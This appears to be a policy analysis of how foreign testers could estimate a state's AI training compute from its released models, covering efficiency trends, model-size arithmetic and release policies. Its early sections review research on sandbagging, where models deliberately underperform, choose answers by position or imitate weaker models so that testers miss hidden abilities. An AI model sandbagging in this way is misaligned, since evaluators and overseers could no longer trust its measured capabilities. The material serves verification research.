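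A tester who can only ask a model questions might look for scores well below what guessing would produce. Guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right. On 100 questions, a pure guesser would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 attempts. A model that scored that low would almost certainly be able to identify many of the correct answers and be avoiding them. Psychologists have used the same idea for decades to identify people who fake memory problems.

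*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models that had instructions to underperform. The models tended to choose options by their position in the list rather than systematically avoid the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up by shuffling the options, which makes such a habit easier to see. The second paper cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

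Larger tests support that caution. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models well, whereas results in 2024 had been mediocre. This suggests that State X would be hard to catch by questioning a model over the internet.

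Even so, a score from queries is useful. If the public model solves a problem, the developer's best model can presumably solve it too.

### Testing with downloadable weights

Testers who have a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and tried to bring out the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of correct work was often enough to recover the ability fully, and fine-tuning on one hidden ability sometimes recovered others.

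Without good examples, the researchers could still often recover the ability by rewarding correct answers, but this was less reliable. If State X's model had hidden abilities beyond those of the available experts, verifiers would also lack examples of correct work to train it on, though they might still be able to check its answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used models whose hidden abilities were harder to restore. Better prompts were enough to recover these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but for writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance in the underperforming models.

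The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in scores doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. A verifier could give the same training to a comparable model from another developer. If State X's model improved much more, hidden ability would be the more likely explanation. The number of training examples needed is also evidence, because a model that reaches expert level after one probably had the ability already.

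Testers can also search a model's internal activity for signs of deception. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews these methods, which work differently from one model to another and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't built for. Another approach is to add small random changes to the weights. This normally makes a model worse, but a sandbagging model sometimes improves because the changes disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance.

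These methods work only on abilities that are still in the weights. If State X publishes a version from halfway through training, fine-tuning can't restore what the model would have learned in the second half. The studies are therefore encouraging about recovering suppressed abilities, but they are of little help when the published model is truly less capable.

Outside safety researchers should soon be able to measure whether a modest amount of fine-tuning restores M4's restricted abilities, once MiniMax publishes the weights. If it does, the restriction will have hidden little from a determined tester and given little protection against misuse.

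### Testing with the developer's cooperation

A cooperative developer can let testers run the same tests on the public model and the unrestricted version. It can also give them versions saved during training and records of the training run. Testers would then not have to guess how much ability the public model had lost.

Foreign governments are the least likely to get this kind of help. MiniMax is offering M4's restricted abilities to Chinese institutions, and the US government's June 2026 order cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

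States already test each other's public models. In a joint assessment, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on July 16, 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to the assessment, the weights were due by July 27, so the institutes apparently began with access that any customer could get.

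Cooperation also depends on State X's honesty, because it could hand over a second weakened version and present it as the full model. The testers would find it better than the public one, as they expected, and might stop looking for a stronger model.

### Whether testing can show what a model cannot do

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because the tester might have written a poor prompt, allowed too little time, or left out a tool the model needed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this kind of reasoning in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* to conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

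A test score can fall well below a model's full ability even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that models did far better at school mathematics problems when the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning written out. Google's PaLM rose from about 18% to 57% on one standard test, with no change to its weights.

The usual reply is that fine-tuning on open weights leaves much less room for hidden ability. If testers train a model on many good examples in a field and it barely improves, it probably has little hidden ability in that field. The studies described above mostly support this. But the researchers built the models themselves, often from small ones, and knew there was a hidden ability to find. A state with a large budget and a strong motive might suppress an ability more effectively than a research team with limited time.

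Both positions seem right for different purposes. No test can rule out that a model has some narrow and dangerous ability, especially one beyond what the testers can do themselves. But to estimate training compute, the verifier only needs to know whether the model's general scores are roughly accurate, and it would be hard to keep a large amount of ability hidden in every field through serious fine-tuning. Even a perfect measurement would apply only to the model tested, and would put no upper bound on the rest of State X's program.

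### Losses in one field and losses in every field

How widely the developer has reduced the model's abilities matters most for a compute estimate. Suppose foreign testers run State X's model on 40 benchmarks, two of which measure hacking. Assume the full model would match the reference model, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points to the average score. The 12-point figure comes from a single science test, so this example is only an illustration.

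| What State X does before release | Change in average score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Lowers both hacking scores by 30 points | −1.5 points | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Lowers all 40 scores by 12 points | −12 points | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

A security expert would consider the 30-point loss in hacking dramatic, but it changes the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.3. Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so the change would be indistinguishable from ordinary error. Because coding and hacking skills overlap, the testers might also notice that a model with excellent coding scores was strangely bad at hacking. They could then leave out the hacking tests and recover the original estimate.

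M4 seems to fit this pattern. Its reviewers were most impressed by its coding, even though MiniMax had restricted abilities that depend on a detailed understanding of code. An assessment that covered only hacking, like the one of Kimi K3, would be a poor basis for estimating M4's training compute, though it would be the right kind of test for judging the danger from the public version.

The 12-point loss in every field lowers the estimate from three times State X's ceiling to less than a third of it. No score would look out of place, because a model trained with less compute would also do worse on everything. This would hurt State X, since its own companies and citizens would have a worse model and foreign customers might buy from someone else. But if it cared more about hiding a violation than about sales, the public scores alone would give the other parties no reason to accuse it.

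Publishing the weights would make a model's weakening harder to hide, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. A very large model with mediocre scores would look suspicious. State X could avoid this by offering the model only through its own servers.

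## What a released model proves: a lower bound on compute

Even a weakened public model took some compute to train. If foreign testers can work out the least it could have taken, they have a lower bound on State X's program, whatever else State X keeps secret. The argument has three premises:

1. The capability that the testers measured is real.
2. State X's own training produced it.
3. No known method reaches that capability with less than a certain amount of compute.

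If all of these are true, State X's program used at least that amount.

The lower bound still holds if a state withholds a better model. Suppose the public model must have taken at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and State X also has a secret model that took 5 × 10^26. State X did use at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its largest run used about 17 times that much. Weakening the public model lowers the bound further. If State X had cut every score by 12 points before release, testers using Epoch AI's slope would put the bound at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also correct but about 170 times smaller than the secret run.

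State X can therefore make the bound useless by hiding models or capabilities, but this can't make the bound wrong. The bound is wrong only if State X seems to have used more compute than it did. This could happen if State X staged the performance, copied another developer's model, or trained more efficiently than foreign experts thought possible. The other parties need to consider all three possibilities before they accuse State X.

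### Whether the capability is real

A state can stage a result most easily when it decides what to show. A government could publish a difficult proof and credit an AI system, even though its own mathematicians had supplied the key idea. Other mathematicians could confirm that the proof was correct, but not who or what had found it. Recorded demonstrations and scores from tests the state ran itself have the same weakness.

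A public model is much harder to fake because outsiders choose the questions. If they send thousands of new problems at once and get good answers within seconds, no hidden team of experts could be writing the replies. State X's servers could still pass the hard questions to a foreign company's model. If State X lets people download the weights, testers can rule this out by running the model on their own computers.

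A high benchmark score can make a model look as if it took more compute to train than it did, even when nobody is faking anything. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks in a way that doesn't carry over to real work. The model may also have seen the test questions during training. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private.

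Extra thinking time can have the same effect, as it partly did with OpenAI's o1-high. If State X's model gets an hour per question and the reference model got a minute, testers will overestimate State X's training compute. They should give both models the same thinking time.

People can also help a model honestly, by writing examples for it to learn from. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and part of that pays for human expertise. The model really gains the ability, so the first premise still holds. But a state with many experts and few chips could use the experts' work to reach a given level of ability with less compute, which affects the efficiency assumption.

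### Whether State X trained the model itself

A developer can save most of the compute by learning from someone else's model. In distillation, it trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, and notes that the usual count covers only the student's training. In 2026, two committees of the US Congress, including House Homeland Security, reported that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from leading American models and replicate their abilities. If State X did this, or started from downloaded or stolen weights, much of the compute behind its model came from outside its own program. The reference model could have been the teacher, since it is equally capable and two years older. The premise is safer when State X's model is better than any model it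 could have copied, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself produce higher ones.

### How little compute State X could have needed

The third premise is about known methods, and State X may have methods that foreign experts haven't discovered. Even for companies that publish some of their work, nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Most of these estimates come from comparing a few released models, whose compute figures are often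 estimates too.

The pace may also have changed in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

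A larger training run also lowers loss, so this doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and its spare computing power within a few months. If gw is right, the recent slope overstates the long-run pace. State X had two full years, so it matters little whether the improvements came gradually or all at once. The timing would matter much more if the reference model were only six months old.

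Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a large part of training that comes after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. A verifier who tracked only loss would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

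*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This suggests that efficiency estimates based on models from 2025 and earlier are, if anything, too low for late 2026.

### Whether State X broke the ceiling

The reference model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and State X reached the same level two years later. To adjust for progress in that time, the verifier divides by the yearly efficiency gain once for each year:

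State X's compute ≈ 3 × 10^26 ÷ (yearly gain)^2

The last column of the table shows how old the reference model could be before the adjusted figure dropped to the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | State X's estimated compute | Compared with the ceiling | Reference model's maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | above | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | below | 1 year |
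| 10 times | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | below | 6 months |
| 50 times | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | below | 3 months |

The same test scores therefore support a finding of either violation or compliance, depending on the rate of gain. The finding changes at a gain of about 1.7 times a year, the square root of three.

Some evidence points to rates near that line. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using typical methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12 times, and better model design reduced it by 3.7 times. The two gains multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, State X's estimate would be 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the ceiling.

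*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a lower rate. It attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to improvements in the core learning algorithm, apart from the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. At that rate, State X would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the ceiling.

Both figures are probably too low for this purpose. The 30% leaves out better training data, which the essay counts separately and considers important. Patel and Han included data, but they used only public methods, ran no experiment larger than 10^19 FLOP, and didn't study reinforcement learning. State X would have benefited from the improvements these figures leave out, so the real rate is probably above 1.7. State X's explanation that its engineers had two more years of research is therefore plausible, and the released model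 doesn't prove a violation.

Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but took about a fifth of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI. If State X had the same advantage over the reference developer, its model would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP even with no progress between the two dates. A ceiling would also give State X a strong reason to seek such an advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a shortage of compute pushes developers towards more efficient, riskier methods, although companies with more compute can run more experiments to find what works.

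The figures in the table are estimates of what State X used, but a lower bound has to hold even if State X trained very efficiently. The verifier should therefore use a rate near the top of the plausible range instead of the most likely one. At 50 times a year, the released model would prove only that State X used at least 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/800 of the ceiling.

That bound is probably too cautious, because simply dividing by time ignores the fact that many efficiency gains are larger in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer with the older design it replaced. In the results that Epoch AI quotes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says that some methods bring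 little benefit in small runs, or even do harm. If State X had trained its model with only 10^23 FLOP, it would have gained less from such methods than the reference developer's successors did in runs a thousand times larger.

It is unclear how much this raises the bound. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolates from there to 10^23. State X's ceiling is a thousand times higher than that.

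A newer reference model would help more than a better theory of efficiency. If the other parties had a model with known compute from the same month as State X's, they would not need to adjust for time and could focus on differences between developers. But the agreement would make such models scarce, because nobody could lawfully train a new one above the ceiling. The existing reference models would get older each year, which would weaken the inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) points to a related problem: as efficiency improves, developers can train dangerous models with less compute, so the ceiling has to come down.

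### Estimating compute from a model's size

When a developer publishes a model's size, a verifier can estimate its training compute without any test scores. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token needs one change for many recent models. In a "mixture of experts", the model has many groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. Only these active parameters add to the arithmetic:

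training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

MiniMax's M2 is a simple case because the company disclosed both numbers. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model has 9.8 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company's newer M4 is much larger. MiniMax reports that it has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active. Using the total instead of the active count would overestimate the model's compute by a factor of about 40.

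The calculation also needs a token count, for which MiniMax's earlier models are a guide. When it launched M3, the model between M2 and M4, MiniMax said it could now expand its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens. If M4's pretraining used 100 trillion tokens, it took

6 × 66 billion × 100 trillion ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

MiniMax says M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pretraining. That adds 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly half of State X's ceiling.

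The token count is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it:

| Assumed training tokens | Pretraining | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2 trillion, as for M2 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 210 trillion | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

M4 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, because reaching that level would have taken about twice the assumed amount of data. It almost certainly used more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold Anthropic now favours, because 21 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach it, and M2 already used more than that.

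This method avoids most of the problems with efficiency. The quality of MiniMax's training methods doesn't change the number of parameters or tokens, and neither does how much of M4's hacking ability the company restricted before release. However, the method requires the verifier to believe the developer.

Once MiniMax publishes the weights, anyone can count M4's parameters and see how many the model uses for each token. But no one can tell from the weights how many tokens MiniMax trained it on, how often it repeated them, or how much reinforcement learning it used, and no one can reliably tell whether it trained M4 from scratch. The 20% figure also needs explaining, because it may not cover all the specialist models that MiniMax merged into M4.

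MiniMax has no obvious reason to understate these numbers, but State X would. It could train a model of M4's size on 300 trillion tokens and declare only 100 trillion, which would make a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP look like one of 4.8 × 10^25. If State X offered the model only through its own servers, it could also understate the parameter count.

A verifier can compare the declared compute with an estimate based on test scores. If the estimate is ten times the declared figure, State X may have lied about its data, but it may also have better methods, or its model may have learned from another model. A large mismatch is a good reason to ask for training records, but it doesn't prove that State X cheated.

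### From one model to the whole program

Even an exact figure for M4's training compute would leave out much of MiniMax's computing. Reinforcement learning accounts for about a sixth of M4's training compute, but MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation together take 30–40% of its research and development compute. The company must therefore do a lot of this work outside M4's final training. Even if it had run no other experiments, this extra reinforcement learning and evaluation would have taken between a quarter and a half as much compute as M4's pretraining.

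State X certainly ran other experiments besides M4's final training run. If that run made up 22.6% of the total compute, the share that Denain and Wu found for MiniMax's spending, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With OpenAI's share of 9.6%, it would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are probably too high, because the shares measure spending and not FLOP. A program of this size would be legal under State X's agreement, which limits the compute of each training run and not the total.

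The gap is large partly because Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 counts only the run that produced the released version as the final run. The estimate leaves out the "derisking" runs that developers use to prepare for that run, even though some of these may be large.

A strict lower bound on State X's program compute can be only slightly higher than the figure for its released model. A verifier can't multiply that figure by ten to allow for experiments, because State X might have skipped most of the experiments that OpenAI ran. Epoch AI points out that a competitor can learn from the leading companies what works, and then repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost.

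Some of the missing compute could itself be a violation. State X could secretly train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the legal limit, and use its answers to train a public model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Testers who estimated the public model's compute perfectly would get 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the limit, and miss the violation. Developers may already train models this way for commercial reasons. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

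## Why released models set no upper bound on compute

A lower bound cannot clear State X of a violation, because State X may also have trained a larger model in secret. To show that it kept to its ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the other parties would need an upper bound, a figure that its largest run did not exceed. The argument for one would have to run like this:

1. State X has released its best model.
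2. Testers have measured everything that model can do.
3. A training run above a certain size would have produced a more capable model.

If all of this were true, State X could not have carried out a run above that size.

Developers often don't release their best model, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026, and tests can miss abilities that a developer has suppressed. But even if State X released every model it trains, published the weights, and let foreign testers examine them without restriction, those models would set no upper bound on its compute, because a developer can use a great deal of compute and gain little capability from it.

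### Compute that leaves no trace in a model

Reaching a given test score with known methods takes some minimum amount of compute, but there is no maximum. A developer can waste compute by choosing poor data, picking the wrong model size, losing weeks of work to faulty hardware, or training long after the model has stopped improving. The only limit on this waste is how many chips the developer has and how long it runs them, and nobody can work out either number from the model's answers.

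Competent companies differ enormously even when they are trying to build the best model they can. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists it beside its estimates of training compute:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
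| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 142 |
| GPT-4, first version (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |

Grok 4 and the Qwen model came out 16 days apart, and their scores on the index are too close to distinguish, but Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute. The time between releases, which greatly complicated the lower bound, explains none of this difference.

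Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure "Speculative", so the true figure could be 31 times lower, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still more than three times the estimate for the Qwen model. Alibaba may also have saved compute by training on other models' answers. Even so, a tester who saw only a score of about 147 in July 2025 would have had to treat anything from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP as possible, a range that includes State X's ceiling. Grok 4 is also only the least efficient model in a short list, so another developer could use even more compute for the same score.

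Experiments are even harder to detect. Suppose State X owns 100,000 H100 chips and runs them all year at 40% of peak speed, performing about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take nine days on those chips. Even if testers determined the model's training compute exactly, they would not know how State X used the chips for the other 356 days. It might have run thousands of small experiments, a few large training runs that failed, or one training run at ten times its ceiling.

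A developer may also choose to delay training a larger model. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Outsiders who judged the company's computing power by its newest model would see slower progress during those months, although Anthropic would have as many chips as before.

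### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta provides a well-known example of a very large run that led to no released model. In April 2025 the company published the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta said that Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, and gave the training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives

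6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the runs took about 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Behemoth therefore took around 13 times as much compute as Scout, the larger of the two public runs. Some of that compute reached the public indirectly, because Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick.

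The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it did poorly in internal tests. The Times also reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning it. Meta appears never to have released Behemoth. Its next flagship was a different model, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as an April 2026 release available only through Meta's own servers.

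Outsiders knew about Behemoth because Meta had promoted it before knowing how it would turn out. If Meta had kept quiet, someone who tested only the Llama 4 family would have put the company's largest run at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who also kept a record of Meta's older models would have been off by a factor of only 1.4, because Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a good reason to keep such records, but it was luck that the older run was nearly as large as Behemoth's.

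Meta wasn't trying to evade an inspector, and Behemoth would have been legal under State X's ceiling. But a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would break the agreement even if it failed, and State X would have no reason to publish the result of a failed run. If it did publish a disappointing model, the low scores would make the run look smaller than it was, and only the size of the weights might reveal how large it was.

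### Rules that limit which models the public can see

A developer can also limit what outsiders observe by adopting a general release policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, issued a 12-page summary of its policy on December 3, 2026. The company still favours open weights, but it now compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading models that developers offer only through controlled services.

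It makes this comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore face the strictest conditions because of one area. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the usual safety assessment |
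| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | After an analysis of the company's "red lines", protective measures, tests without server-side filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only if the analysis finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

L3 weights also need the committee's approval, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Committee members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and the company may invite outside experts.

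These tiers apply to downloadable weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses its website and its programming interface (API) separately. According to Liu, it does this because it loses much of its control once people have the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that a model approved for online use doesn't automatically qualify for publication, so DeepSeek might offer its best models only through its servers.

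Foreign testers could still question a model like that, but they could not fine-tune it, count its parameters or check whether DeepSeek had changed it since the last test. They might not get access at all, because the company can also cancel an online release if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. Its other options then include replacing the model with a different version or removing dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Either change would give the public a different model from the one DeepSeek first assessed.

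The policy is not a ban, even at the top tier, and verifiers can use the model card that DeepSeek has promised with every release. The card is to include the number of parameters, a description of the training data, a summary of the safety results and the reasons for releasing the model. But ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek also does not have to publish a card for a model it keeps internal.

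DeepSeek's conditions for publication matter for a compute estimate because they depend on other developers' models. The easiest route is open only to models that are weaker, in every risk area, than something the public can already download. The conditions get stricter as a model approaches the frontier, so the rule may cause DeepSeek's published weights to trail its rivals in hacking or biology even if the company can build stronger models.

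A stricter, hypothetical version of the rule shows how this could hide a growing lead. Suppose State X publishes only models that score at least 5 points below the best foreign public model and offers nothing stronger online. The foreign frontier rises 10 points every six months, while State X's internal models gain 20.

| Month | Best foreign public model | State X's best internal model | State X's best public model | Apparent position of State X | True position of State X |
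|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 behind | level |
| 6 | 110 | 120 | 105 | 5 behind | 10 ahead |
| 12 | 120 | 140 | 115 | 5 behind | 20 ahead |
| 18 | 130 | 160 | 125 | 5 behind | 30 ahead |

Foreign models gain 5 points every three months, so anyone who compared public models would always find State X three months behind. Its public scores would keep rising, which would look like healthy progress, but how fast they rose would depend entirely on its rivals' progress. A compute estimate based on those scores would also reflect the rivals' pace.

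DeepSeek's rule is looser than this, and there is no sign that the company is ahead of anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro model was about level with a closed model released five months earlier, which would have put it below L3 in that area. The rule would hide a lead only if DeepSeek caught up. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. If 刘 is right, DeepSeek might publish more than its policy implies.

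### What it means to be "months behind"

In late 2026, several widely quoted estimates put Chinese AI a few months behind American AI. Nearly all compare models that anyone can download with models that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

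The same calculation put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. American companies sell much stronger closed models, so this does not mean that the United States is six months behind in AI. Similarly, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the lag of China's best downloadable model and leaves out any stronger Chinese model whose weights are not public. MiniMax, for example, has not published M4's weights yet and keeps its research model internal.

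Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests to estimate the lag in its title. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the finding in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on October 23. On general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models released in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by fitting a trend to METR's time horizons.

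AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. On 70 short tasks that each measure a particular skill, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

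CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models.

These studies are good evidence about public models. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that Moonshot, a Chinese company, could build a model that performed about as well on a broad index as one Anthropic had released nine weeks earlier. But Moonshot may have reached that level some time before the release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

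Internal models are a different matter, because both countries have them. With every gap measured in months of progress at the public frontier,

internal lag = public lag + American release gap − Chinese release gap

Suppose the public lag is three months and the American release gap is also three months, a little shorter than the one for Claude Mythos Preview. If the best Chinese model is one month ahead of the best public Chinese model, China is really five months behind. If it is six months ahead, the two countries are level, and if it is nine months ahead, China leads by three. We can measure the public lag from public models, but not the Chinese release gap.

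Forecasts of a widening gap are also hard to interpret, because a gap can grow for reasons other than a shortage of compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The headline names no particular models, and nine months is the upper end of a forecast range. The causes it lists include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese developers fell behind because they had fewer chips, a growing lag would indicate less compute. If they fell behind because they could no longer train on American models' answers, the lag would grow even if they had the same number of chips or somewhat more.

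DeepSeek's policy could have a similar effect. The October figure for hacking predates the policy, but later figures may partly measure how cautious Chinese companies have become about publishing weights.

### Why a large hidden lead would be expensive

Many people in the industry would find this too sceptical. Strong models are worth a lot of money, so companies want to sell them. On this view, the best public model can't stay far below the best internal one for long, so it gives at least a rough upper bound on compute.

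*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attributes its rise to coding and other tasks that AI agents carry out. A company that kept a comparable product off the market would lose more than $5 billion in sales each month, roughly 10 to 45 times what it costs to train a model with 10^26 FLOP at the prices given earlier. The lost profit would be smaller, since serving customers takes a lot of computing, but few companies could ignore lost sales on that scale.

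A hidden lead also loses its value quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so if Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back that long, it would have launched against an equal model that anyone could download. The bigger the lead, the more a company gives up by waiting, so large hidden leads should be rarer than small ones. And a country with several competing developers would have to persuade all of them to wait.

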